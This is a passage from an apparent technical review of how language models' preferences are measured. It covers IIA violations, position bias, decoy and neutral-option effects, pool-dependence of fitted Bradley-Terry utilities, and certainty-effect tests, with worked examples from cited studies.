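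A mixture of rankings can also produce cycles if the rankings disagree in a particular way. With equal weights on A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Cycle rates mainly detect this kind of disagreement, so a model with several quite different rankings can still have a low cycle rate.

The studies also used different models and questions. Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and asked them to compare items of the same kind, while Mazeika and colleagues asked about much more varied outcomes.

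Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of the sets of three films they could check, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in simulations from their fitted Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that the models' choices are more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and report the same pattern for strong transitivity. However, the simulations made each choice at random, with probabilities set by the scores, while the real models answered almost deterministically. When every choice probability is 0% or 100%, strong transitivity fails only if there is a cycle, so testing it gives no information beyond the cycle count. A single ranking applied with almost no randomness would produce very few cycles, so the cycles in the film data need another explanation, such as position bias or genuine intransitivity.

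A failure of the strong condition distorts the gaps between fitted utilities more than their ranking. In the 60/40 example, a single set of scores would correctly predict the majority choice in all three pairs. But no set of scores could reproduce all three probabilities under identically distributed noise, so the estimated distance between A and C, and any exchange rate based on it, would depend on how often the researcher had asked about each pair.

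## What happens when options are added to a model's menu

Utilities that fit a model's choices between two options well may still fail to predict its choices among three. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this by asking twelve language models to choose an investment portfolio for the year. They described each portfolio only by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary. One question offered a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. In some questions they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others.

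### Internal scores as utilities

The models had to answer with a single letter. Before answering, a language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. At a temperature of 1, it then picks each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This is the first section's rule for menus of several options, so Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities.

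The researchers read the scores directly in seven open-weight models. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, 50 for each three-option menu. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returns its probabilities, so one query was enough.

In the red-bus/blue-bus example, correlated noise changes the odds between two options whose values stay fixed. With access to a language model's scores, we can rule out this explanation, because randomness enters after the model has computed them, and independently for each token. The odds between two letters can therefore change only if the gap between their scores changes.

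To remove position bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the order of the portfolios, and averaged the results. If a portfolio scores 2.5 higher than the other when it comes first and 0.5 lower when it comes second, its corrected lead is 1.0.

They then calculated six measures of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it checks | Range across the twelve models |
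|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model prefers a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether the model passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Whether preferences among three portfolios avoid cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
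| IIA | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse one joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

The models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk, and most had few or no cycles. Their low reflexivity scores come from position bias, which Buchanan and Foster consider harmless when the portfolios are identical. The bias also distorted choices between different portfolios. When one portfolio offered more return for more risk, the open models chose the same position in both orders 14% of the time. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good according to the fitted utilities.

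Across all twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's results, the correlation between the scores for position bias (reflexivity) and IIA is only about 0.24. Gemini scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and failures of IIA are closely related, because some models did badly on both.

### How far the odds moved

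The IIA score I can be converted into the factor by which the odds between the original two portfolios changed:

change in odds = 2/I − 1

A score of 1 means the odds don't change, and a score of 0.5 means they change threefold, so odds of 6 to 1 become 18 to 1 or 2 to 1. The last column of the table gives κ, the amount by which a model's score rises for each unit of fitted utility, so a model with a larger κ chooses more decisively.

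| Model | IIA score | Approximate change in odds | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15-fold | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6-fold | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2-fold | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1-fold | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0-fold | 0.39 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0-fold | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4-fold | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1-fold | 0.31 |
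| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6-fold | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5-fold | 1.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4-fold | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 0.04 |

These conversions are rough because each IIA score is an average over many questions. If the odds stay the same in half of the questions (a score of 1) and change ninefold in the other half (a score of 0.2), the average score is 0.6. That converts to a 2.3-fold change, even though the odds didn't change by that amount in any question.

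Sampling error also lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. If a model satisfied IIA exactly and chose one portfolio over the other 80% of the time, chance alone would reduce its average score to about 0.8 with 50 answers from each menu. The average would be even lower if the model almost always chose the same portfolio. The open models' scores don't have this error, and they include both the lowest and the highest in the table. Rewording the questions changed the open models' IIA scores by at most about 0.16.

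### Why the ranking can survive

A large change in the odds often doesn't change the choice. In questions that traded return against risk, the average gap between the two scores was 4.2, or odds of about 67 to 1. After a fivefold fall, the odds are still 13 to 1, and the model nearly always prefers the same portfolio. When the fitted utilities were about equal, the average gap was 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. A fivefold fall reduces those odds to 1.2 to 1, which is almost even.

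*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that the main influences on choice persisted in larger menus. In this 2025 shopping experiment, six models, including GPT-5 and o3, chose among three products instead of two. Having the highest rating still had the largest effect, raising a product's chance of being chosen by 74 to 98 percentage points, while being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57. The experiment did not test whether the odds of choosing one particular product over another stayed the same when a third was added.

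The third portfolio may also make a model less decisive without changing how it values the other two relative to each other. If every gap between scores halved in the larger menu, odds of 67 to 1 would fall to 8 to 1, for an IIA score of about 0.22. The ranking and the relative distances between portfolios would not change. Buchanan and Foster assume that κ is the same in every menu, and the IIA score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the score can't distinguish a drop in decisiveness from a change in relative values.

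Decisive models are also at a disadvantage on this measure. Gemma 4 has the lowest IIA score and the largest κ, while Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score and the smallest κ. Dividing the logarithm of the change in odds by κ gives the equivalent difference in return. By this rough calculation, the third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's preference by about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 4, so Gemma 4 is the more stable of the two despite its lower IIA score.

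### Training a utility function into a model

The fitted utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose the choice is between an 8% return with a standard deviation of 15% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. A model with a β above about 0.0037 prefers the safer portfolio, and one with a lower β prefers the riskier one. The estimates also depended on wording. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.009 with the original wording but only 0.0002 when Buchanan and Foster presented the same information more compactly.

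They then retrained this model to have a β they chose. When they trained it mainly to match the target utilities on two-option menus, with a target β of 0.0001, the utility function explained 99.97% of the variation in the gaps between scores on those menus. Yet the IIA score was 0.355, equivalent to more than a fourfold change in odds. A utility function can therefore fit a model's choices between two options almost exactly and still give the wrong odds when a third is added.

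The IIA score rose to 0.948 when Buchanan and Foster added training examples with a third portfolio and penalised the model for changing the odds. For a target β of 0.0045, the score rose from 0.587 to 0.800. Training can therefore reduce sensitivity to the menu, at least for the kind of option included in the training.

All these results come from single-letter answers without written reasoning, and the twelve models were not the newest available. In a separate check, Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before answering, but they did not test IIA there. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more decisive. It also increased position bias in all four models and reversed its direction in one.

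More recent models can also be sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard and a premium product. The menu stayed the same while the reason for the purchase varied, such as a treat or a routine replacement. The reason affected choices most when the model would otherwise have been unsure, and neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect. Reasoning may also fail to remove menu effects, but this experiment can't show that because it didn't vary the menu.

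### One more option in a classification task

Noise inflates measured changes in the odds, so a good test has to repeat identical menus. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each option in a list. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev sorted news stories by topic, and users' requests, including messages to a bank, by purpose.

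For each text, the study compared the right answer with the strongest wrong one, first as a pair and then with a third option added. It repeated the menus and used the differences between identical calls to estimate and subtract the noise. The analysis covered the 647 texts for which both original answers had a probability of at least 5%.

Every kind of added option changed the odds. In the two main datasets, the log-odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, a 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold change in the odds, compared with a typical difference of 0.15 to 0.17 between identical calls. Even an unrelated news topic that took no more than 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. But an added option rarely changed the top answer. Across all the bank messages, it did so in 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% when the option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

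The paraphrase test is a version of the red-bus/blue-bus problem. The table shows the average probabilities and two predictions. The fixed-score prediction assumes that the paraphrase has the same score as the original wording.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| With the paraphrase | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Prediction with fixed scores | about 49% | about 25% | about 25% |
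| Prediction if the model treats both wordings as one option | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

For Jev, adding the paraphrase mostly drew probability away from the wrong answer it reworded, much as adding a blue bus mostly draws riders away from the red one. This violates IIA, but it is more sensible than obeying it, because rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the right one. Laya-421M, the small model from the first section, erred by giving more probability to a wrong category after rewordings of it were added to the list.

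The shift also grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift in the log-odds was 0.26 for 4 options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255, where the odds changed by a factor of nearly three. Accuracy fell from 85.3% with 2 options to 81.4% with 255. Padding from the same subject area had a smaller effect.

One way to avoid menu effects is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Rajput and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the shifts, but the option with the highest yes-probability was the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's usual choice. With 128 options, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% for Jev's usual choice. The other options apparently give Jev information about which distinctions matter.

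Rajput and colleagues measured classification, in which each text has a right answer, rather than preference. A classifier's probabilities can reasonably depend on the list of categories, because the list gives some information about what each category means, whereas a portfolio's return and risk mean the same thing whatever else is on the menu. With preferences, we also have no accuracy score for judging whether answers to a full menu or to separate questions are the better guide.

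### Hundreds of options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to show a model the whole comparison pool and ask for its favourite, even though this could save many questions. They tested models on tasks with one correct answer and up to 640 options. GPT-5.4 identified the correct medical diagnosis 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three smaller models scored below 10% at 640.

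Adding options can lower a model's accuracy even if the scores of the existing options stay the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 98.5% against four wrong answers with equal scores. Adding 635 more wrong answers with that same score lowers the right answer's probability to about 29%, as IIA requires.

The effect of position is better evidence of a problem with long lists. Lin and colleagues kept the wrong answers the same and moved only the right one. The later it appeared, the less often the model chose it, and this effect was stronger in longer lists. With 160 possible diagnoses, the three smaller models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Prompt length explains little of this, since adding thousands of words of irrelevant text affected accuracy much less than adding options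 did.

Lin and colleagues improved accuracy at 160 options by about 20 percentage points, either by having the model choose within small groups and then among the winners, or by combining its answers from several shuffled lists. Both methods should also help when measuring preferences, because a fixed order would otherwise make early options look more valuable than they are. Neither guarantees that preferences measured in a small group will match those in a long list.

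### Decoys

A decoy is an added option that is worse than one original option in at least one respect and better in none, but better than the other original option in some respect. Suppose one job candidate has more experience and another has better qualifications. A decoy might have the same qualifications as the first candidate and slightly less experience. Adding the decoy often increases the share of people who choose the first candidate. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. When an option's share rises after another option is added, that is the strong evidence of changed values described in the first section.

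GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the decoy effect when they played a recruiter, even after being warned about decoys. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) also examined the effect and found that training models to follow instructions made them more prone to such biases. All these models are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was worse than both of the others, so it was not a decoy in this sense and gave no reason to favour either. It still changed the odds between them, whereas changing the prize on an unattractive long shot had not affected people's choices between the other two lotteries. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite of an attraction effect in Jev. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, improving the odds of the right one. However, they chose these options for their similarity in meaning,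 and a similar category is not an inferior version of another the way a weaker candidate is.

### Adding a "no preference" option

Questions that force a model to choose may turn a slight leaning into an apparent ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this on GPT-4o's valuation of lives in different countries, which Mazeika and colleagues had reported. They asked about every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders. When GPT-4o had to rate its preference on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries scored higher than others. When they added a fifth point for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

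Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings are largely a product of the question format. The forced scale explains why GPT-4o expressed a preference, but not why it favoured particular countries after averaging over both orders. Its leaning may be too weak to show when a neutral option is available, or it may have learned to say that lives are equal whenever the format allows it. If the second explanation is right, the leaning could still affect a decision with no neutral option.

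Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, which imply more than a tendency to favor one of two equal options. If a model valued one life in country X as much as ten in country Y, it would rather save one person in X than five in Y. A model that valued all lives equally would save the five, even if it could answer "no preference." Adding a neutral option to questions like this one, with unequal numbers of lives, would test the exchange rates more directly.

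Neutral answers also affect the choices of models other than GPT-4o, and on questions that aren't about lives. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

The models also chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, from which the researchers derived a second ranking of the same 16 values. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions made the two rankings more similar. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because the remaining answers reflected clearer preferences. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave so few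 decisive answers that little data remained for ranking the values.

"Depends" also means something different from "equal". A model may clearly prefer either truthfulness or privacy in each case, yet have no general preference between them. A single utility for each value can represent indifference, but not a preference that varies with the case.

The utilities also depend on how researchers count neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues left them out, while Zhou and Ackerman counted invalid replies as half a vote for each option. Suppose a model answers "equal" nine times out of ten and chooses option A once. Dropping the neutral answers gives A a choice frequency of 100%, which suggests a very large difference in utility, while splitting them evenly between the options gives 55%, which suggests almost none.

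## How the pool of outcomes affects fitted utilities

Replacing the other outcomes in the comparison pool can change the utilities a study reports for a kayak and a horse, because the fitting program uses every comparison that involves either one. The replacement can't change a language model's choice between the two if the model answers each question in a new conversation.

### When the fitted model is true

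Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices exactly, with a score of 0.9 for the kayak and 0.3 for the horse. The odds between two outcomes then depend only on their own scores. We could compare the kayak and the horse with pets, government shutdowns or asteroid impacts, and with enough answers the fitted gap between their scores would always be 0.6.

The pool would still affect which utility counts as zero, because Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility in each pool to zero. If three outcomes have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, centring turns them into −1, 0 and 1. If we replace the third outcome with one worth 9, the centred utilities are −3, −2 and 5. The first two are each 2 lower than before, but the gap between them is still 1.

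The unit of utility can change too, because choices alone don't fix the scale. If the fitting program scales utilities by the spread of the whole pool, adding an asteroid impact makes the gap between the kayak and the horse look smaller.

The pool also affects how precisely utilities are estimated. An outcome that always loses to both the kayak and the horse gives almost no information about the gap between their utilities, while one that sometimes beats each gives much more.

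### How a ranking can reverse

If the fitted model is false, the pool can change the ranking. Let A be a kayak with a paddle and B a horse with a saddle, and suppose a language model chooses each of them half the time. C, the kayak without the paddle, loses to A 90% of the time, because the paddle is the only difference, but to B only 60% of the time, because a kayak and a horse are hard to compare. For the same reasons, D, the horse without the saddle, loses to B 90% of the time and to A 60%. Utilities fitted to A, B and C therefore rank A above B, while utilities fitted to A, B and D rank B above A.

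No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the choices among A, B and C. The odds are 9 to 1 for A over C and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so the odds for A over B should be 6 to 1, but they are even. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, which the table shows for the case where each pair appears equally often.

| Pair | Actual choices | Fit with A, B and C | Fit with A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 61% | 39% |
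| A over C | 90% | 79% | – |
| B over C | 60% | 71% | – |
| A over D | 60% | – | 71% |
| B over D | 90% | – | 79% |

A scores 0.44 higher than B when the pool includes C, but 0.44 lower when D replaces C. When a study asks about all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank outcomes by their average share of wins. That share is 70% for A and 55% for B in the pool with C, and 55% for A and 70% for B in the pool with D.

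The fitted scores can differ between pools even if the model's values stay the same, because correlated noise between similar options is enough to shift them, as with the red and blue buses. Prediction accuracy would not reveal the problem, since both fits correctly predict the more popular option in every pair that has one. A pool that contained both C and D would give A and B equal scores, so a varied pool can cancel the bias, but only if it is balanced.

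The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues handles this example better. It can match the choices among A, B and C exactly by giving A and B the same mean and B a larger variance. With D in place of C, the means would still be equal, but A would have the larger variance. But suppose C beats B 60% of the time and the first pool is otherwise unchanged. To match these choices, A's mean would have to be above C's and C's above B's, yet A's and B's would have to be equal. The best fit puts A above B, and a mirror-image D would again reverse the order. This reversal requires choices that violate weak transitivity, and cycles are rare in large models' choices, so Thurstonian means are probably less prone to this problem than Bradley-Terry scores.

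Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a single utility with identically distributed noise in nearly all their tests, so the Bradley-Terry model is probably false for many language models. Alempaki and colleagues re-examined decision by sampling and found a similar problem in people's fitted utility curves.

### Which pairs the study asks about

The pool also affects fitted utilities when an adaptive algorithm chooses which pairs to compare, because it leaves most pairs out. If it never selects the pair A and B, the fitted gap between their utilities depends on their comparisons with C. The log-odds are 2.20 for A over C and 0.41 for B over C, so the gap is 1.79, and the fit predicts that A beats B 86% of the time. Including a direct comparison of A and B lowers the gap to 0.44.

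The algorithm favours pairs that seem close in utility, so changing the pool changes which outcomes each one is compared with. The chance that two outcomes are compared directly also depends on the size of the pool. The formula for the number of comparisons covers 7% of the pairs among Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, but would cover about 19% in a pool of 150.

The optional last step, which treats confident predictions as answers, could make this kind of error worse. If the program counted 86% as confident, it would record the prediction about A and B as an answer, even though the model has no preference between them.

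Unequal coverage mainly reduces precision if the fitted model is true, but if the model is false, the estimates depend on which comparisons receive the most weight. The lead researcher recalls that in preliminary tests, utilities from the selected pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities from all pairs. Even with this close overall match, outcomes of similar value could switch ranks.

### Zero points, anchors and ratios

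Moving the zero point of a utility scale adds the same constant to every utility, which changes their ratios but not the predicted choices. If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 2, the second seems twice as good. Adding 1 to both gives 2 and 3, a ratio of 1.5. So we can't say that one outcome is twice as good as another unless the zero point has a defined meaning.

One solution is to include the same anchor outcome in every fit and set its utility to zero. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) used "no change" as the anchor when they compared five language models' utilities for 50 outcomes across different writing tasks. A positive utility means the model prefers the outcome to no change. They decided against centring each set of utilities on its own average, because a shift in the average would look like a shift in every outcome's utility.

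An anchor also has to be measured well, since an error in its estimate shifts all the other utilities by the same amount. It sets only the zero point, so A and B could still switch order when D replaces C.

Even when a utility scale has a meaningful zero, ratios are unstable if one of the utilities is close to it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study of which interactions language models seem to like, gives a score of 2.30 to positive personal reflection, 0.70 to coding and 0.13 to legal and compliance tasks. Personal reflection scores 3.3 times as high as coding and about 18 times as high as legal work. If the zero were 0.1 higher, the first ratio would rise to only 3.7, but the second would rise to 73. If it were 0.2 higher, legal work would have a negative score and its ratio would be meaningless.

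For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each writing task, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. For Mistral Small 4, the result was 2.5 for the median pair but more than 155 for one pair in twenty. Utilities near zero probably account for much of that difference. The calculation ignores minus signs, so it can't show when an outcome has moved from better than no change to worse.

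Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates don't depend on where zero is set, because they come from the quantities at which two utility curves reach the same height. Raising both curves by the same amount, or stretching both by the same factor, leaves those quantities unchanged. But a shift that affects one good more than another can still change the rates. Suppose A and B are lives saved in two countries, both curves have a slope of 0.5, and the gap between them moves from 0.44 in favour of A to 0.44 in favour of B. One life in A would go from being worth 2.4 lives in B to about 0.4, nearly a sixfold change, even though the model's answers about the two countries had not changed.

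### Rankings against different baselines

The clearest evidence that the comparison set matters comes from studies in which one language model judges others. The judge reads two models' replies to the same instruction and picks the better one. To save money, researchers often compare every model with a single baseline and rank the models by how often they beat it.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models this way with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline to produce 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

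The judge's overall preferences contained no cycles, but they didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so a single set of scores would give them equal win rates against Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Small differences like this can reorder models with similar scores. Some of the changes in rank may also be due to chance, and the two percentages don't separate those from the rest.

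Even if a judge ranks the replies to each instruction consistently, its ranking of the models can depend on the baseline they are compared with. Suppose model X writes better code and model Y writes better essays. Against a baseline that is poor at code but beats X at essays, Y wins on both tasks and X wins only on code, so Y ranks higher. Against a baseline that is poor at essays but beats Y at code, X ranks higher. In Xu and colleagues' tests, though, the judge was also inconsistent on individual instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions in four groups of three models, and position bias explained only some of the violations.

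Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of precision in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline, and compared the results with a ranking based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the all-pairs ranking. The ranking from the worst baseline, o3, ordered 21 pairs differently.

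The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the other models compared. The share of comparisons that distinguished between two models accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines did. Much of the dependence on the baseline could therefore arise even if a single set of scores were correct.

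Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Once they had adjusted for reply length, this raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. But the scores depend on all the models in the tournament instead of one baseline, so a different set of opponents could still change them. The judges were assessing the quality of replies, so these effects may differ in size for preferences between outcomes.

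### How to measure the effect

No published study appears to have fitted a language model's utilities for the same outcomes in several pools and compared the results. The examples above show that the pool can bias utilities, but the size of the bias in real models is unknown.

Some studies have come close to testing whether an outcome's fitted utility changes with the pool. Mazeika and colleagues added descriptions of future changes in a model's preferences to their original outcomes and refitted all the utilities. They used the results to study whether models accept changes to their values, not to check whether the original outcomes' utilities had changed. Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of models at each of several sizes, but measured agreement with human rankings, not whether two models kept the same relative scores. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*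 (2026) tests whether one utility per item can explain a model's answers to different types of question, but keeps the items the same. Zhou and Ackerman used four pools, but these covered separate subjects, from religions to US policies.

A direct test would start with about 20 target outcomes and several sets of background outcomes, some similar to the targets and some very different. The experimenter would ask about every pair in both orders, with each question in a new conversation, and fit the utilities separately for each background set. Every fit would use the same answers about pairs of targets, so any change in the gaps between the targets' utilities would have to come from comparisons involving background outcomes. To allow for differences in zero and unit between fits, the experimenter could express each gap as a share of the gap between two fixed targets whose utilities are far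 apart.

Random error would also make the fits differ. The experimenter could estimate how much by fitting utilities separately to two halves of the answers from the same pool, and by simulating a chooser with one fixed utility function. The pool matters if fits from different pools differ clearly more than random error would explain. Repeating the test with adaptive selection would then show how much the choice of pairs adds to the differences.

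Much of this can be done with answers that have already been collected. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios. Trhlik and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs of their 50 outcomes and released the answers. Researchers could fit the 14 outcomes about human life from that set twice, once with the money outcomes and once with the world events. The money outcomes and world events would have to be close enough in value to the human life outcomes to win some of the comparisons. The pool used to estimate GPT-4o's exchange rates between countries also contained sums of money, but nearly all of them ranked below the lives saved, so they could have had little influence on the gaps between countries.

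## The certainty effect and expected-utility tests in language models

Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to a pool of ordinary outcomes. They fitted a separate utility for each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. Under expected-utility theory, the two are equal. But a model can nearly pass this test and still show the common ratio effect.

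### Two tests of expected utility

If lottery L pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the error for that lottery is

|U(L) − [p₁·U(x₁) + … + pₙ·U(xₙ)]|

Mazeika and colleagues averaged this error over many lotteries. An independence test, such as a pair of common ratio questions, needs no fitted utilities.

Suppose a model's fitted utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.82 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000, and we add Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries to the pool.

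| Option | Average utility of its prizes | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The model prefers A to B and D to C, even though its average error for the three lotteries is only about 0.008. Scaling has brought C and D so close together that a tiny error reverses their order. Only an error of zero for every lottery would guarantee independence.

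A model can also have a large error while obeying independence perfectly. The gaps between fitted utilities depend on how consistently the model chooses, and it may choose more consistently between poor lotteries than between good ones. Suppose each lottery's fitted utility is the square root of its expected utility. The model then ranks lotteries exactly by expected utility, but an even chance of $4,000 or nothing has a fitted utility of 0.71 instead of 0.50. The first test therefore checks whether measuring utility by choice consistency gives the same scale as measuring it by lotteries.

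In the 2025 study, the utility a model assigned to a lottery was closer to the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes in more capable models. The average error fell as scores on the MMLU knowledge test rose, both for lotteries with stated probabilities and for implicit ones, where the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. In one implicit lottery, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68 for implicit lotteries, though errors there could come from the model's probabilities as well as its values.

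This is good evidence that larger models take probabilities into account sensibly. The test can't detect a certainty effect or its reverse, because it doesn't compare choices before and after scaling, and taking the absolute value removes the direction of each error.

### The certainty effect in models of 2023

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Belinkov and colleagues ran an early test of the certainty effect. They used Kahneman and Tversky's two questions and close variations, with prizes between $2,400 and $5,000, several wordings and both orders of the options. Their bias score is how often a model chooses the smaller prize when it is certain, minus how often it does so when both options are risky. A model that chooses the smaller prize 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second scores 0.20.

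They compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and suitable responses.

| Model family | Before tuning | After instruction tuning | After further training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | – |

The score rose in all three families, but the rise for T5 was not statistically significant. GPT-4 scored 0.20 when the prompt also contained one unrelated example question, and the highest-scoring GPT-3 version fell to 0.43 in that format.

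The bias score is a difference between two shares, so noise alone can make it positive, a weakness that Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe in the usual common ratio test. The expected-utility chooser in the earlier example, who took the safer option 88% of the time before scaling and 62% after, would score 0.26. Most of the scores in the table are at most slightly higher than that. But if a chooser obeys expected utility and errs less than half the time on each question, her two shares can differ by at most 50 percentage points, and the same limit holds for the average over many such choosers. The version of GPT-3 that scored 0.67 therefore violated independence, at least when the prompt contained no example.

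Instruction tuning may also have had less effect than the table suggests. The untuned Mistral model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The untuned model apparently already had the leaning, but it didn't show until the added choices made the question format easier to follow.

The measure could detect a reverse certainty effect, which would have given a negative score. However, the lotteries made a negative score unlikely because they all came from the small region where people usually show the standard effect. Few of these older models worked through a problem before answering.

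### Reasoning models and expected payouts

Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, and this changes their choices between lotteries. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several small open models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on the four expected-utility axioms. Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. The completeness score partly measures position bias, because an answer that changed with the order of the options counted as a violation.

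Tak and colleagues' independence questions were much easier than Allais's. In their example, option A is a 67% chance of $30 and option B is a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Option A is plainly better, just as a certain $30 is better than a certain $20. The prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Anyone who follows that instruction satisfies independence, because maximising the average payout is one way of maximising expected utility. A failure on such a question would therefore be a mistake in arithmetic or in following instructions, not a certainty effect in either direction.

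A separate experiment, which gave no such instruction, offered sure amounts from $10 to $100 against gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of winning, whose average payout was up to 15% above or below the sure amount. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where the gamble's average payout equaled the sure amount. When reasoning was turned off, the average payout often had little effect on models' choices.

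A model that always takes the higher average would show neither the certainty effect nor its reverse. In Kahneman and Tversky's questions, it would choose the $4,000 gamble both times, because the gamble's average payoff is higher ($3,200 versus $3,000, then $800 versus $750). But every question in this experiment had a sure option, and every gamble's chance of winning was above 25% and below 80%. The experiment did not test whether the model would also calculate averages in Kahneman and Tversky's questions, though it is reasonable to guess that it would.

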